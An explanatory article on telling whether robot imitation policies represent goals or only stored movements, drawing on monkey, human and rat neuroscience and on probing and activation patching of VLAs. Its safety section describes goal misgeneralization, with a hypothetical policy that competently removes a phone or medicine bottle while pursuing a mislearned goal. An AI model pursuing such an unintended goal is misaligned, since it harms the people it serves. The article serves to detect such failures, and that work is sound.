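# Detecting Whether a Learned Policy Represents Goals or Only Motor Patterns

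## What it means for a policy to represent a goal

A policy is a trained system that maps what an agent observes, and any instruction it receives, to the agent's next action. Many robot policies learn by imitation. A demonstrator, usually a person steering the robot by remote control, performs a task repeatedly, and a training program adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. The demonstrator had a goal, but the recordings contain only camera images, the movements that followed, and sometimes a written instruction.

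A policy can succeed after such training because it has a goal representation, an internal state that varies with the outcome sought rather than the movement used, and that steers behaviour towards that outcome. It can also succeed on motor patterns alone, by reproducing stored movements or paths without adapting them to where the target now is or what the user now wants. An observer may see no difference in familiar surroundings. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with animals, and one of their methods was to train monkeys to grasp with reverse pliers, which close when the hand opens.

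### How a robot policy learns from demonstrations

The standard method is behavioural cloning. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write a policy as a probability distribution π(a | h, g) over actions a, given the history of observations h and a task condition g, such as an instruction. Behavioural cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | h, g) over the demonstrations, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where the demonstrator took them. The formula contains no term for the outcome, and g is an input to the policy, such as the words "put the cup on the tray", rather than a goal represented inside it. If the images already determine what the demonstrator did next, a network can reach a low error with outputs that hardly depend on g.

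The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. If the policy represents a goal, that representation is a pattern in these activations.

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some, such as OpenVLA, do everything in one network. Others have two parts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes this layout in π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA. A vision-language part, which has about three billion parameters in π0.5, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller action expert, with 300 million parameters in π0.5, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short run of movements. The expert receives information about the scene and the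 instruction only through the activations of the vision-language part. One part could therefore represent a goal and the other the details of movement, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

Policies often fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. The shift can come from the environment, such as a new kitchen or an unfamiliar cup, or from the policy's own actions. Gao and colleagues describe a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to a view no demonstration contains, which makes the next action less reliable, and the errors can grow. A policy may therefore imitate recorded actions closely and still fail to finish the task. This complicates tests for goals, because a policy that does represent the outcome can also fail in a new scene.

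### One cup, several levels of description

Suppose a robot arm learned to put a cup on a tray from 200 demonstrations. Every demonstration used the same instruction, with the cup and tray in the same places on the table. The arm now succeeds almost every time.

The policy might encode a series of joint commands, such as turning the shoulder and elbow to set angles and closing the gripper after four seconds. It might encode the path of the hand through space, which different joint angles could produce. It might encode a fixed point on the table, so that the hand gets there by any convenient path and then closes. It might encode the identity of the object and reach for the cup wherever it is. Or it might encode the outcome the demonstrator wanted, a cup standing on the tray.

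Research on how brains process observed actions divides actions into similar levels. *Motor system recruitment during action observation* lists four: muscle activity, the movement in space and time of the effector (the body part or device that carries out the action), the short-term aim, and the long-term intention. *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops in the expression and acquisition* illustrates the top level with the difference between grasping an object and grasping it to eat it.

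Policies therefore fall on a scale between representing movements and representing goals. A policy that steers for a fixed point on the table represents more than particular movements, since it can get there by many paths, but it represents nothing about cups. This can occur in deployed architectures. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a VLA that reliably put a can of soup into a basket until they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, after which it put the soup on the floor. They call the suspected cause a "coordinate-bound motor program". The scale also has no natural top. Putting the cup on the tray is an outcome relative to the arm's movements and a means relative to clearing the table, so a tester has to name the level in question before asking whether the policy reaches it. A policy can also be at different levels at different moments,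 for instance by tracking the cup with its cameras while reaching and then carrying it to a memorised point.

### Why success in training settles nothing

Let c be the cup's position and c₀ the spot where it stood in every demonstration. One policy sends the gripper to c₀, and another locates the cup and sends the gripper to c. Because c equals c₀ in all the demonstrations, the two policies produce the same actions, have the same imitation error and succeed equally often. More demonstrations at the same spot would not distinguish them, and neither would testing on held-out recordings from the same table. The same problem arises at each step of the scale, because joint angles, hand path, location, object and outcome either all vary together in the training data or all stay fixed.

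Ease of learning often determines which policy training produces. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this as shortcut learning, in which a policy exploits a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule. If the training data are narrow, the policy associates a task with particular scenes, camera positions or trajectories, and more data help only when they add the missing variation.

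The correlation need not be perfect. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained both motions in equal numbers, but each motion occurred more often with one background colour. In tests against the white background that had usually accompanied the horizontal pull, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. The robot could already perform both motions, but the background colour influenced which one it used.

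The same difficulty arises in studying brains. People and monkeys often move differently when they grasp the same object for different purposes. *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron that seems to respond to the purpose may therefore be responding to the movement. In both cases, the remedy is to change something that was constant. The table lists what each hypothesis about the cup policy predicts under four such changes.

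| What the policy encodes | The cup stands elsewhere | The instruction now names the sink, not the tray | A box blocks the usual route | A differently built arm takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | Closes on air at the old spot | Repeats the old motion | Hits the box | Hand ends up in the wrong place |
| Hand path | Closes on air at the old spot | Repeats the old motion | Hits the box | Traces the old path, if the new arm can |
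| Fixed location | Closes on air at the old spot | Goes to the tray's usual place | Goes round the box to the old spot | Reaches the old spot by a new path |
| Object identity | Picks up the cup | Picks up the cup, takes it to the tray | Goes round the box to the cup | Picks up the cup by a new path |
| Outcome wanted | Puts the cup on the tray | Puts the cup in the sink | Goes round, shifts the box, or slides the cup | Gets the cup onto the tray by any workable means |

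Each change tests a different step on the scale, so no single test can replace all four. Moving the cup tests whether the policy represents an object or only a location, and blocking the route tests whether it represents a location or only a path. A new arm mainly tests whether the policy represents anything more abstract than joint commands. A new instruction tests whether it represents an outcome or only an object.

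Three complications make these predictions less clear-cut in practice. First, a policy may have one fixed goal that no instruction alters, so it would fail the instruction test and still represent an outcome. Second, the new-arm test depends on what the policy outputs. Gao and colleagues note that OpenVLA outputs displacements of the hand plus a gripper command, and a separate controller turns such outputs into joint movements. If that controller also does the conversion on the new arm, a successful transfer is partly due to the controller. Third, failure can come from a lack of skill, because a motion that suits one arm may be beyond another's abilities, whatever the policy represents. How the arm fails is therefore more informative than whether it fails. Groping clumsily around the cup's new position is evidence that the policy represents the goal but lacks skill, while closing smoothly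 on nothing at the old position is evidence that it has only a motor pattern.

### A three-part standard

Behaviour alone leaves open what is going on inside, and "represent" is a loose word. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ways in which scientists and philosophers employ it. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. In a stronger sense the information must also be relevant to the system's tasks or available in a format that later processing could use. In the strongest, the system must actually use it, so that the state has a causal effect on what happens next. A claim that a policy represents a goal needs the strongest sense, and something more besides. The standard has three parts:

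1. The internal state follows the outcome when outcome and movement come apart.
2. Changing the state redirects behaviour towards a different outcome, by movements fitted to the present scene.
3. Both of these hold outside the training conditions.

The clause about fitted movements in the second part is needed to distinguish a goal from a stored path. Suppose an experimenter alters some activations in the cup policy and the arm heads for the sink. This shows that the activations have a causal effect, but a stored path to the sink would have one too. If the experimenter first moves the sink and the arm goes to its new location, a stored path no longer explains the result. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the capacity of goals to combine with new knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. It also illustrates why movements cannot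 stand in for goals. A rat has one route that passes a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that passes the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

This standard is less demanding than some definitions because its three parts don't require prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. A policy could meet the standard here with a simple internal marker for the target and a flexible skill for reaching it. Whether it also predicts outcomes is a separate and harder question.

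### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. To build one for the cup policy, a researcher runs the policy in many scenes, records the activations at one layer, labels each recording with the variable of interest (say, which object the instruction names), fits the probe on some recordings and tests it on the rest. Researchers usually keep the probe linear, a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful probe could compute the answer by itself. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the retina, whose signals contain enough information to identify an object, but only after much further processing. A good score shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the policy uses it. If target and movement always went together in the recordings, the score also cannot show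 which of them the probe has learned to detect.

Cross-condition decoding addresses part of that last problem. The researcher trains a probe in one condition and tests it, without retraining, in another, such as with the left arm and then the right, or with the cup at one end of the table and then the other. Chatzimichail and colleagues apply the method to neurons, training a classifier on recordings of a monkey grasping objects and testing it on recordings of the same monkey watching a person grasp them. If the probe still works, the two conditions share at least part of a code. When both conditions require nearly the same movement, that shared code could be a code for the movement, so the useful comparisons keep the outcome the same and change how the agent reaches it. A probe can fail to transfer even when the policy holds the same information in both conditions, because the policy may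 arrange that information differently in each.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces activations in one run of a network with those from another and observes what changes. In the procedure Wulff and Cangelosi describe, the experimenter first runs the policy on a clean input, such as the correct instruction, and saves the activations. The policy then runs on a corrupted input that differs in one respect, such as "left" in place of "right". Finally, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but substitutes the saved clean activations at one chosen layer. The effect of that layer is M(patched run) − M(corrupted run), where M is a score computed from the output. A large effect means that the layer carries information on which the behaviour depends. Each layer or position needs its own run, so thorough searches of large models take a lot of computation. If M measures closeness to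 the originally demonstrated movement, it can reveal that the patch carried something relevant, but a goal and a stored path would both raise the score. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to let the patched policy act in a scene where the old path no longer leads to the target. Some researchers copy in activations at every time step of an episode and call the procedure injection; others use the term resampling.

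### Why the difference matters for safety

People who deploy a robot policy have usually watched it succeed, but the cup example shows that past success can reveal little about what the policy will do next. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure under new conditions. In capability misgeneralization, the policy becomes incompetent. The arm that closes on empty air is an example, and although it may break something, the fault is at least easy to notice. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose the cup policy had learned to keep a certain patch of table empty. It would have passed every test that resembled the demonstrations, but it would later carry off a phone or a medicine bottle left on that patch just as smoothly and carefully.

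The two faults also need different repairs. A policy that fails because it lacks competence should improve with better skills and a better model of how the world responds. Ngo and colleagues argue that the same improvements can make goal misgeneralization worse in a policy that plans, because the policy then pursues the wrong outcome more effectively. A developer who cannot tell which fault a policy has may well choose the wrong repair, and scores from the training conditions will not reveal the mistake.

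## How neuroscientists separate goals from movements

When a monkey picks up a raisin, its fingers close at the same moment it gets the food. A neuron that fires at that moment could be controlling the fingers or representing the goal of getting the raisin, and repeating the task won't show which. Neuroscientists have designed many tasks that separate the movement from the goal. People testing learned policies can use most of these designs, and should also consider the objections that other researchers raised against them.

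### Pliers that close when the hand opens

Umiltà, Escola and colleagues (2008), in *When pliers become fingers in the monkey motor system*, trained monkeys to grasp objects with two kinds of pliers. Normal pliers close when the monkey closes its hand, but reverse pliers close when it spreads its fingers. The two tools therefore require opposite hand movements to achieve the same goal.

The team recorded from two areas, F5 and F1. F5 is part of the ventral premotor cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, and F1 is the primary motor cortex. *Grasping actions and social interaction* (Rozzi and Coudé, 2015), a review of the monkey research, describes F5 as mainly coding the goals of acts such as grasping or tearing, and F1 as mainly implementing movements. F1 is the only motor area that connects directly to the spinal neurons that drive the muscles.

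A neuron that fires when the bare hand closes on food could be tracking the goal or the movement. If it tracks the goal, it should fire whenever the jaws of the pliers close on the object, whatever the fingers are doing. If it tracks the movement, it should fire whenever the fingers close, which with reverse pliers releases the object. Umiltà and colleagues found that neurons active during hand grasping also became active during grasping with both tools, "as if the pliers were now the hand fingers". In F1, some neurons also followed the goal, but others fired with the hand's opening or closing, whichever way the jaws moved.

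The F1 result should make a tester cautious about inferring what a component represents from its position in the system. F1 is one step from the muscles, yet it contained signals tied to the goal alongside signals tied to the fingers. Similarly, the action expert of a VLA might represent goals, and its vision-language part might hold little more than a cue for a stored path.

Reversing the hand movement leaves much else unchanged. With either tool, the monkey sees two tips close on an object and feels resistance when they meet it, at about the same stage of the trial. A neuron tuned to the sight of the closing tips, or to the timing of the trial, would pass the pliers test without representing any goal. This concern is realistic because *Activity in ventral premotor cortex is modulated by vision of own hand* reports that seeing one's own hand alters activity in this part of the brain.

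Two further controls reduce the worry. One is to vary how success looks and feels. Rozzi and Coudé describe F5 neurons that fire when a monkey takes food with its right hand, its left hand or its mouth, which look and feel quite different to the animal. The same neurons do not fire during similar finger movements with another purpose, such as scratching. The other control is to test the monkey in the dark. In the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), a parietal region that sends F5 information about the shapes of objects, some neurons fire during grasping only if the monkey can see. Others fire equally in the dark and do not respond when the monkey merely looks at an object. The visual problem is especially serious for a robot policy because camera images are its main input. A probe for "cup grasped" may detect only the image of a gripper touching a cup.

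Even a neuron that passes all these controls may not contribute to the animal's behaviour. Rozzi and Coudé review experiments in which researchers temporarily inactivated F5 or AIP. The monkeys could no longer shape their hands to fit the object while reaching for it, yet they grasped it correctly once they touched it. So they weren't paralysed, and they evidently needed these areas to fit a grasp to an object they could see. But inactivation disrupts everything an area does, so it can't show that the behaviour depends on the particular neurons whose activity tracked the goal with both kinds of pliers. To show that, an experimenter would have to change only the goal signal, which is very difficult in a brain and fairly easy in a neural network.

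### The same grasp for a different purpose

The pliers experiment kept the goal fixed and changed the movement. Fogassi and colleagues (2005) did the reverse. Their monkeys reached for an item and grasped it in the same way, then either ate it or put it in a container. *Goal Representation in Human Anterior Intraparietal Sulcus* (Hamilton and Grafton, 2006) summarises the result: single cells in the inferior parietal lobule responded to an act when it was part of a sequence leading to one goal, but not when the same act was part of a sequence leading to another. This was true whether the monkey performed the act or watched someone else perform it.

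This design has confounds. The arm goes somewhere different after the grasp, so a neuron might be preparing that next movement. The experimenters also placed the container close to the monkey's mouth, which made the two paths nearly alike, and the neurons largely kept their preferences. Eating is also more rewarding than putting things away, which could explain a neuron's preference. Bonini and colleagues (2011) varied how much the monkey valued its food reward, and neurons that preferred grasping to eat or grasping to place did not switch. Their preference did depend on whether the monkey had information about the final goal when it grasped, as one would expect of a signal about purpose. Chatzimichail and colleagues pointed out that the grasp itself may vary with its purpose, so an experimenter has to measure whether the movements match.

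The two designs test for goals at different levels. A neuron that passes the pliers test represents something like taking hold of an object, while one that distinguishes eating from placing represents the purpose of taking hold of it. In the cup and tray example, the first neuron would correspond to a policy that gets hold of the cup by any available means. The second would correspond to a policy whose activations, as the gripper closes, already depend on whether the cup will go to the tray or the sink.

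### Watching someone else use the tool

Some neurons in F5, called mirror neurons, fire both when a monkey performs an act and when it sees another individual perform a similar one. They matter here because a policy trained on demonstrations also has to relate the demonstrator's actions to its own.

In *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping*, Rochat, Caruana and colleagues (2010) recorded mirror neurons in two monkeys that had learned to grasp with pliers. The monkeys watched an experimenter grasp with a hand, grasp with pliers, or spear food with a stick. Nearly all the neurons that responded to the sight of a grasping hand also responded to grasping with pliers, and many responded to spearing, which doesn't involve gripping the food. Firing began earlier and was stronger for the hand than for either tool. Rochat and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond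 to different actions that share a goal, but that the response depends on how closely the observed action resembles the monkey's own hand grasp.

The graded responses show that the neurons' code is only partly independent of the means. A yes-or-no test of whether the neurons generalise from hand to tool would have missed this, because the result would have been yes.

*Mirror neurons responding to observation of actions made with tools* describes neurons in the lateral part of F5 that respond more strongly to actions made with a stick or pliers than to similar actions made with a hand or mouth. They also fire when the monkey itself grasps something with its hand or mouth. This would be stronger evidence for a goal code if the monkeys had not spent two months receiving food from experimenters who used those tools. They could have learned to associate the sight of the pliers with grasping food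 through repetition. Generalisation across effectors, such as hands and tools, is therefore much better evidence for a goal code when the subject has had no chance to learn the pairing.

### Decoding across hand and tool in people

Researchers can seldom put electrodes into healthy people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* (Gallivan, McLean and colleagues, 2013) combined fMRI with a human version of the reverse pliers.

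Thirteen people lay in the scanner and either grasped a block or just touched it. In some runs they used the right hand, and in others they held reverse tongs, whose ends open as the hand closes. On each trial the participant saw the block, heard through headphones which action to perform, and waited twelve seconds until a beep signalled them to move. The researchers analysed brain activity from the last four seconds before the beep, when the participant had a plan but had not yet moved, so feedback from the movement could not have affected the results.

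They then trained a classifier to tell "about to grasp" from "about to touch" using the pattern of activity across an area's voxels, separately for the hand and the tongs. In the decisive test, called cross-condition decoding, they trained it on hand trials and tested it on tong trials, and vice versa. The block was also in a different place in hand runs than in tong runs, so neither finger movements nor the block's position in view could explain a successful transfer.

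The areas fell into several groups:

- A classifier trained on one effector worked on the other in four areas: the posterior and middle parts of the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe) and the dorsal and ventral premotor cortex.
- In the motor cortex and the anterior part of the intraparietal sulcus, classifiers could predict the action for the hand and for the tongs separately, but did not transfer between them.
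- Some areas allowed prediction for only one effector. The superior parieto-occipital cortex did so for the hand, and the supramarginal gyrus for the tongs.

The motor cortex result shows how training separate probes can mislead. A tester who trained one probe on hand data and another on tool data would have found the action decodable in both cases and might have reported a goal representation. Only the transfer test showed that the hand and tool codes differed.

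Average decoding accuracy was only about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, which Gallivan and colleagues attribute partly to noise in planning signals. When they compared the three kinds of decoding within each area, only a few differences were statistically significant, although in the motor cortex hand decoding was reliably better than transfer. They also point out that decoding may fail because an area doesn't take part in the task, because it responds similarly to both actions, or because its patterns differ in ways the classifier can't detect.

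The hand and tong trials shared the same spoken instruction, so cross-decoding would succeed even in an area that only registered the word "grasp". Gallivan and colleagues checked the primary auditory cortex, and cross-decoding did succeed there. However, it appeared in the fourth brain image of the planning phase, while in the parietal and premotor areas it generally appeared in the fifth or sixth. This difference makes a lingering response to the sound an unlikely explanation for the parietal and premotor results, but it does not rule out that participants silently repeated the instruction while they waited. The problem is harder to avoid in a VLA because the written instruction is present at every step and is identical for both robot bodies, so a probe that transfers from one gripper to another may only be detecting the words of the instruction.

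### Repetition suppression: one population or two

Suppose a brain area is equally active when someone plans a hand movement and when they plan a foot movement. Average activity cannot show whether the area contains neurons that serve both limbs or separate hand and foot neurons side by side, because each voxel in the scan covers so many cells.

Repetition suppression can separate goals from movements, at least in favourable cases. It relies on neurons tending to respond less when the feature they encode occurs twice in a row. Hamilton and Grafton used it to look for goals. Suppose one group of neurons responds to seeing someone take a cookie, and another group of equal size responds to seeing someone take a computer disk, so the total signal is the same for both events. If the viewer sees the cookie taken twice in a row, the cookie group responds less the second time and the signal drops.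 If the viewer sees the cookie taken and then the disk, the disk group responds at full strength. A drop after repeated goals, with no drop after repeated movements, therefore indicates that the area distinguishes goals.

Twenty people watched short films of a hand taking one of two objects. The objects could swap sides between films, so the hand could take the same object by a new path or a different object by the same path. The goal was either new or repeated relative to the previous film, and so was the path, which gave four conditions with 120 trials each. Because novelty depended only on the previous film, every film appeared in all four conditions, so differences in how the films looked could not favour one condition.

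Two places in the left intraparietal sulcus responded less to a repeated goal, whatever path the hand took. The effect in the more anterior one survived correction for multiple comparisons. Repeated paths reduced the response in a visual area and near the upper premotor cortex.

Different objects need different grips, so the area might encode finger shape instead of goals. Hamilton and Grafton had chosen pairs of objects of similar size and shape, and found that the hand's configuration changed at least as much between approaches from the left and right as between objects. In a later experiment, they separated goal from grip directly by showing 31 people a hand taking a wine bottle or a dumb-bell with either the fingertips or the whole hand. Repeated goals again reduced activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, and repeated grips reduced it in other areas.

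Hamilton and Grafton (2007) explain that their earlier work defined a "goal" by the identity of the object grasped, which they distinguish from the outcome an action brings about. On the scale from joint commands to outcomes, the cookie experiment therefore gives evidence at the level of the object, but it can't show that the area represents what the person wanted the cookie for. The experiment also tested only people watching others act. Hamilton and Grafton link the region to the viewer's own behaviour by citing work in which magnetic stimulation of it delayed people's correction of a grasp when the goal changed.

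Heed, Leone and colleagues (2016), in *Functional versus effector-specific organization of the human posterior parietal cortex*, applied the method to the original question about hand and foot. Participants pointed at remembered targets with the right index finger, the right big toe or the eyes, and the effector either repeated or changed from one trial to the next. The target's location changed on every trial, so only the effector could repeat. The researchers analyzed data from 16 people after excluding seven who had lost too many trials to errors such as stray eye movements.

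The table shows what three kinds of neural organisation predict for a hand trial, depending on the trial before it.

| What the area contains | After a hand trial | After a foot trial | After an eye trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by hand and foot | Reduced | Reduced | Full response |
| Separate hand and foot neurons, intermingled | Reduced | Full response | Full response |
| Neurons shared by hand, foot and eye | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

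In the anterior part of the superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain, the results fitted the first row. The response to a hand trial was smaller after another hand trial than after an eye trial, and foot trials showed the same pattern, but whether a hand trial followed a hand or a foot trial made no detectable difference. Neighbouring patches were specific to one limb. Most participants showed the overlap between hand and foot individually, so it was not an artefact of averaging people with hand-specific areas and people with foot-specific ones.

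Further back, an area active for all three effectors showed no suppression. This fits the third row, where every trial repeats something the neurons encode, leaving no fresh response for comparison. It would also fit an area where suppression does not occur under these conditions, so Heed and colleagues call their reading tentative. They also found that responses in some areas grew with repetition, which could have meant that activity left over from the previous trial was distorting the results. They reconstructed the time course of the signal and found no lasting shift of that kind.

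Heed and colleagues showed that the hand and foot use some of the same cells. But because the target always changed, the suppression cannot show whether those cells encode the person's goal, the place they were pointing to. The researchers suggest that the area may map a visual target onto the body or represent the body's current posture.

### What the muscles reveal about observation and imagination

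In another method used with people, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch. A larger twitch means the cortex was more ready to use that muscle. Cattaneo and colleagues (2009) measured these twitches in a thumb muscle while people watched an experimenter use normal and reverse pliers.

When the experimenter opened and closed the pliers with nothing to grasp, the twitches followed the experimenter's hand movements. When the pliers grasped an object, the twitches followed the goal and grew as the jaws closed on the object, even though the two tools required opposite hand movements. When participants imagined using the pliers themselves, the twitches followed the movements they would have had to make. The same muscle, measured in the same way, thus tracked goal or movement depending on the task. Testing a component under one condition is therefore not enough to label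 it "goal-coding", and a policy tested in a scene with no target might well show only movement codes.

In *Action Observation and Effector Independency*, Betti, Deceuninck and colleagues (2019) analysed responses from 25 people who watched a woman grasp and lift a small upright bar with her hand, foot, mouth, elbow or knee. The researchers delivered the pulse shortly before contact and recorded from two muscles in the viewer's hand, one that moves the index finger and one that moves the little finger. The index-finger muscle responded more than the little-finger muscle when viewers saw a grasp by hand, foot or elbow. The researchers conclude that seeing a grasp activates the muscles people normally use for grasping, even when the grasp is made with another body part, though they note exceptions.

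This response represents the goal abstractly only with respect to what the viewer sees, because it activates the viewer's own habitual way of grasping. A policy could similarly recognise many different demonstrations as grasping and respond to each with one stored gripper routine. It would then pass any test that varied only the demonstrator's body, so the tester also has to vary what the policy itself must do.

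### Feet that have never grasped, and people without hands

People have long experience of coordinating their hands with each other and with tools, so similarities in how hands and tools move may come from practice. In *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?*, Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022) studied the foot, with which people have almost no such practice. They tracked fourteen people reaching for a block with the right hand and the right foot, and twelve people grasping blocks of three widths between finger and thumb or between the first two toes.

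The early part of the movement was nearly identical for the hand and the foot. In grasping, the hand took 0.316 seconds to reach its top speed and the foot took 0.320. In reaching, the hand took 0.310 seconds and the foot took 0.321. Because a small sample can miss a difference, Liu and colleagues also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "a difference" and "no difference". Values under one third count as support for no difference, and theirs were 0.28 and 0.32.

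The foot and hand differed later in the movement. The whole grasping movement took 1.58 seconds with the foot and 1.09 with the hand, almost entirely because the foot took longer to slow down. Both opened wider for wider blocks, but the foot adjusted less and much later. This is partly because of anatomy, since the toes could spread only about 45 millimetres and the foot opened to its limit for every block. Lack of practice may also have contributed, as the researchers had to discard 20% of the foot trials and under 5% of the hand trials.

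Liu and colleagues interpret the matching early phase as the result of a plan that does not depend on the effector, and they attribute later corrections to skill specific to the limb. The evidence is indirect, because they measured no brain activity and two limbs might share a speed profile for other reasons. The division into phases is still useful to a tester, because an unfamiliar effector should be slow and clumsy near the end of a movement even if the plan is shared. The early phase is therefore the fairer place to look for transfer.

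A more drastic version of the design tests people who lack the effector altogether. Some theories hold that people recognise an action by covertly simulating it with their own body. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes how to test such theories with people born without upper limbs. If recognising hand actions requires simulation, these people should have measurable difficulty, so doing as well as everyone else would show that simulation is not necessary.

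Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight such people with 27 controls. In ordinary films of mimed actions, such as playing the guitar, the eight recognised hand and arm actions as efficiently as the controls. When the researchers showed the actors only as a few moving dots at the joints, the group was significantly less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. In an earlier analysis of five of these people, three had shown this deficit and two had not. The effect became clear for the group only after the researchers tested three more.

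A person can understand what a hand is doing without ever having had the motor pattern for it, but having the pattern appears to help when the evidence is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that covert imitation may keep a puzzling movement in memory long enough to interpret it. Likewise, if a tester disables a component of a policy and performance in clear scenes doesn't change, the component may still matter in dim or cluttered ones. Recognising a goal in someone else's behaviour is also a different ability from pursuing it, so a policy could have either without the other.

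### Separate codes for the limb and the movement

Most of the human work so far relies on indirect measurements. In *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body*, Willett, Deo and colleagues (2020) recorded directly from electrodes in the brains of two people with paralysis who were taking part in a brain-computer interface trial. Most of the results come from one of them, a man paralysed from the neck down. Cues on a screen told him which movement to attempt with which limb. Because his arms and legs hardly moved, he had little movement to see or feel, which answers much of the objection that sensory feedback explains the signals.

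The electrodes lay in a part of the premotor cortex that textbooks assign to the hand. It responded to attempted movements of the whole body, and its activity was partly compositional, meaning that one component specified the limb and another the movement. If r(l, m) is the list of firing rates across the electrodes when limb l attempts movement m, a compositional code has the form

r(l, m) ≈ r₀ + a(l) + b(m),

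where r₀ is a baseline, a(l) depends only on the limb and b(m) only on the movement. If the area instead encoded muscles, the patterns for the left and right wrist would be unrelated, because the two wrists have no muscles in common.

To test this for the two sides of the body, the researchers subtracted each side's average pattern, which removes the part that encodes only the side, and correlated the remainders. Matching movements of the two arms, such as extending the left and right wrists, had an average correlation of 0.52, against −0.07 for movements that did not match. For the legs, the correlations were 0.73 and −0.14. A perfectly compositional code would give a correlation of 1 for matching movements in noise-free data, so the sharing is substantial but incomplete. The code also linked arms with legs, so that the pattern for closing the hand resembled the one for curling the toes.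 Willett and colleagues suggest that this could help people transfer a skill between limbs, since the brain would only have to replace a(l) and keep b(m).

These results rest heavily on one paralysed man, and long disuse might have rearranged his motor cortex. *Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces* notes that several studies found only limited reorganisation after such injuries. More direct evidence comes from *A mosaic of whole-body representations on the human precentral gyrus*, in which Deo, Okorokova and colleagues recorded from 20 electrode arrays in eight people with three different causes of paralysis and again found correlated patterns for matching movements of different limbs. The finding may not extend to the primary motor cortex. Deo told The Transmitter, in *Single neuron recordings zoom into blurry map of human motor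 cortex*, that the laboratory regards the recorded area as "more of a premotor cortex". Willett and colleagues also cite recordings from the primary motor cortex of macaques in which the patterns for the two arms were uncorrelated.

The term b(m) stands for a movement. Curling the toes and closing the hand are similar movements, and neither has a goal until there is something to grasp. A probe trained on one limb and tested on the other could therefore succeed even if no goal is represented. This makes changing the effector a weaker test than it looks when the new effector makes the matching movement. Reverse pliers avoid this problem because they reverse the movement b(m) while the goal stays the same.

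### Three design rules for testing policies

Tests should keep the goal fixed and reverse the movement, because a goal code and a movement code would then produce opposite results. If the movement changes only slightly, a code that loosely tracks movement can be mistaken for a goal code. The tester should also vary how success looks to the cameras, as in the comparison of hand and mouth. If the policy takes instructions, wording the same request in different ways helps separate the goal from the text that names it. Recording before contact removes the effects of touch and of the finished scene.

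**One method holds the movement constant and changes the goal.** For the cup policy, the simplest case is one grasp with two destinations, the tray and the sink. The tester compares activations as the gripper closes, before the paths separate, and measures the movements in that interval to confirm that they match. If the destination can't be decoded from those activations, the policy may not need it yet. The monkeys' neurons likewise distinguished eating from placing only when the monkey had information about the final goal. Behavioural experiments follow the same principle when they make a food worthless to a rat and watch whether it still goes to the food's usual place.

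**The test should use an effector that the policy has not practised with.** Training on both bodies can teach two separate routines that produce the same result, or an association like the one the monkeys may have formed between pliers and food. Using an untrained effector rules out both. The policy will usually perform worse with it, so the tester should decide beforehand which parts of the behaviour ought to survive, such as the choice of target and the early direction of travel, but not the final closing of the grip. Where there are enough data, the tester should report accuracy within each body as well as across them, because a transfer score of 55% is a small drop if the probe scores 56% on the body it was trained on, but a large one if it scores 95%.

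## Behavioural tests: moving the target and changing the instruction

The easiest tests to run need no access to a policy's activations. The tester changes the scene so that a policy seeking a goal will act differently from one repeating a movement, then observes what the policy does. Psychologists devised two of these tests for rats. In one they moved the animal's starting point, and in the other they made its reward less desirable.

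### Place or turn

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) started rats from two opposite arms of a cross-shaped maze. For eight rats, the food was always in the same place, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For another eight, the food was always to the right, so its place changed with the start. All the rats that had to learn a place did so within eight trials, but five of those that had to learn a turn had not learned it after 72.

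Packard and McGaugh (1996) used a similar maze to test what rats had learned. During training, the rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same side arm, so a rat that remembered the place and a rat that remembered the turn behaved identically, like the policies whose cup never moves. On days 8 and 16, the experimenters started the rats from the opposite arm, where the old turn led away from the food's usual place. Most rats went to the place on day 8, but by day 16 most repeated the turn. When the experimenters briefly silenced the caudate nucleus in some rats on day 16 by injecting lidocaine, an anaesthetic, those rats went to the place again, so they had not forgotten where the food was.

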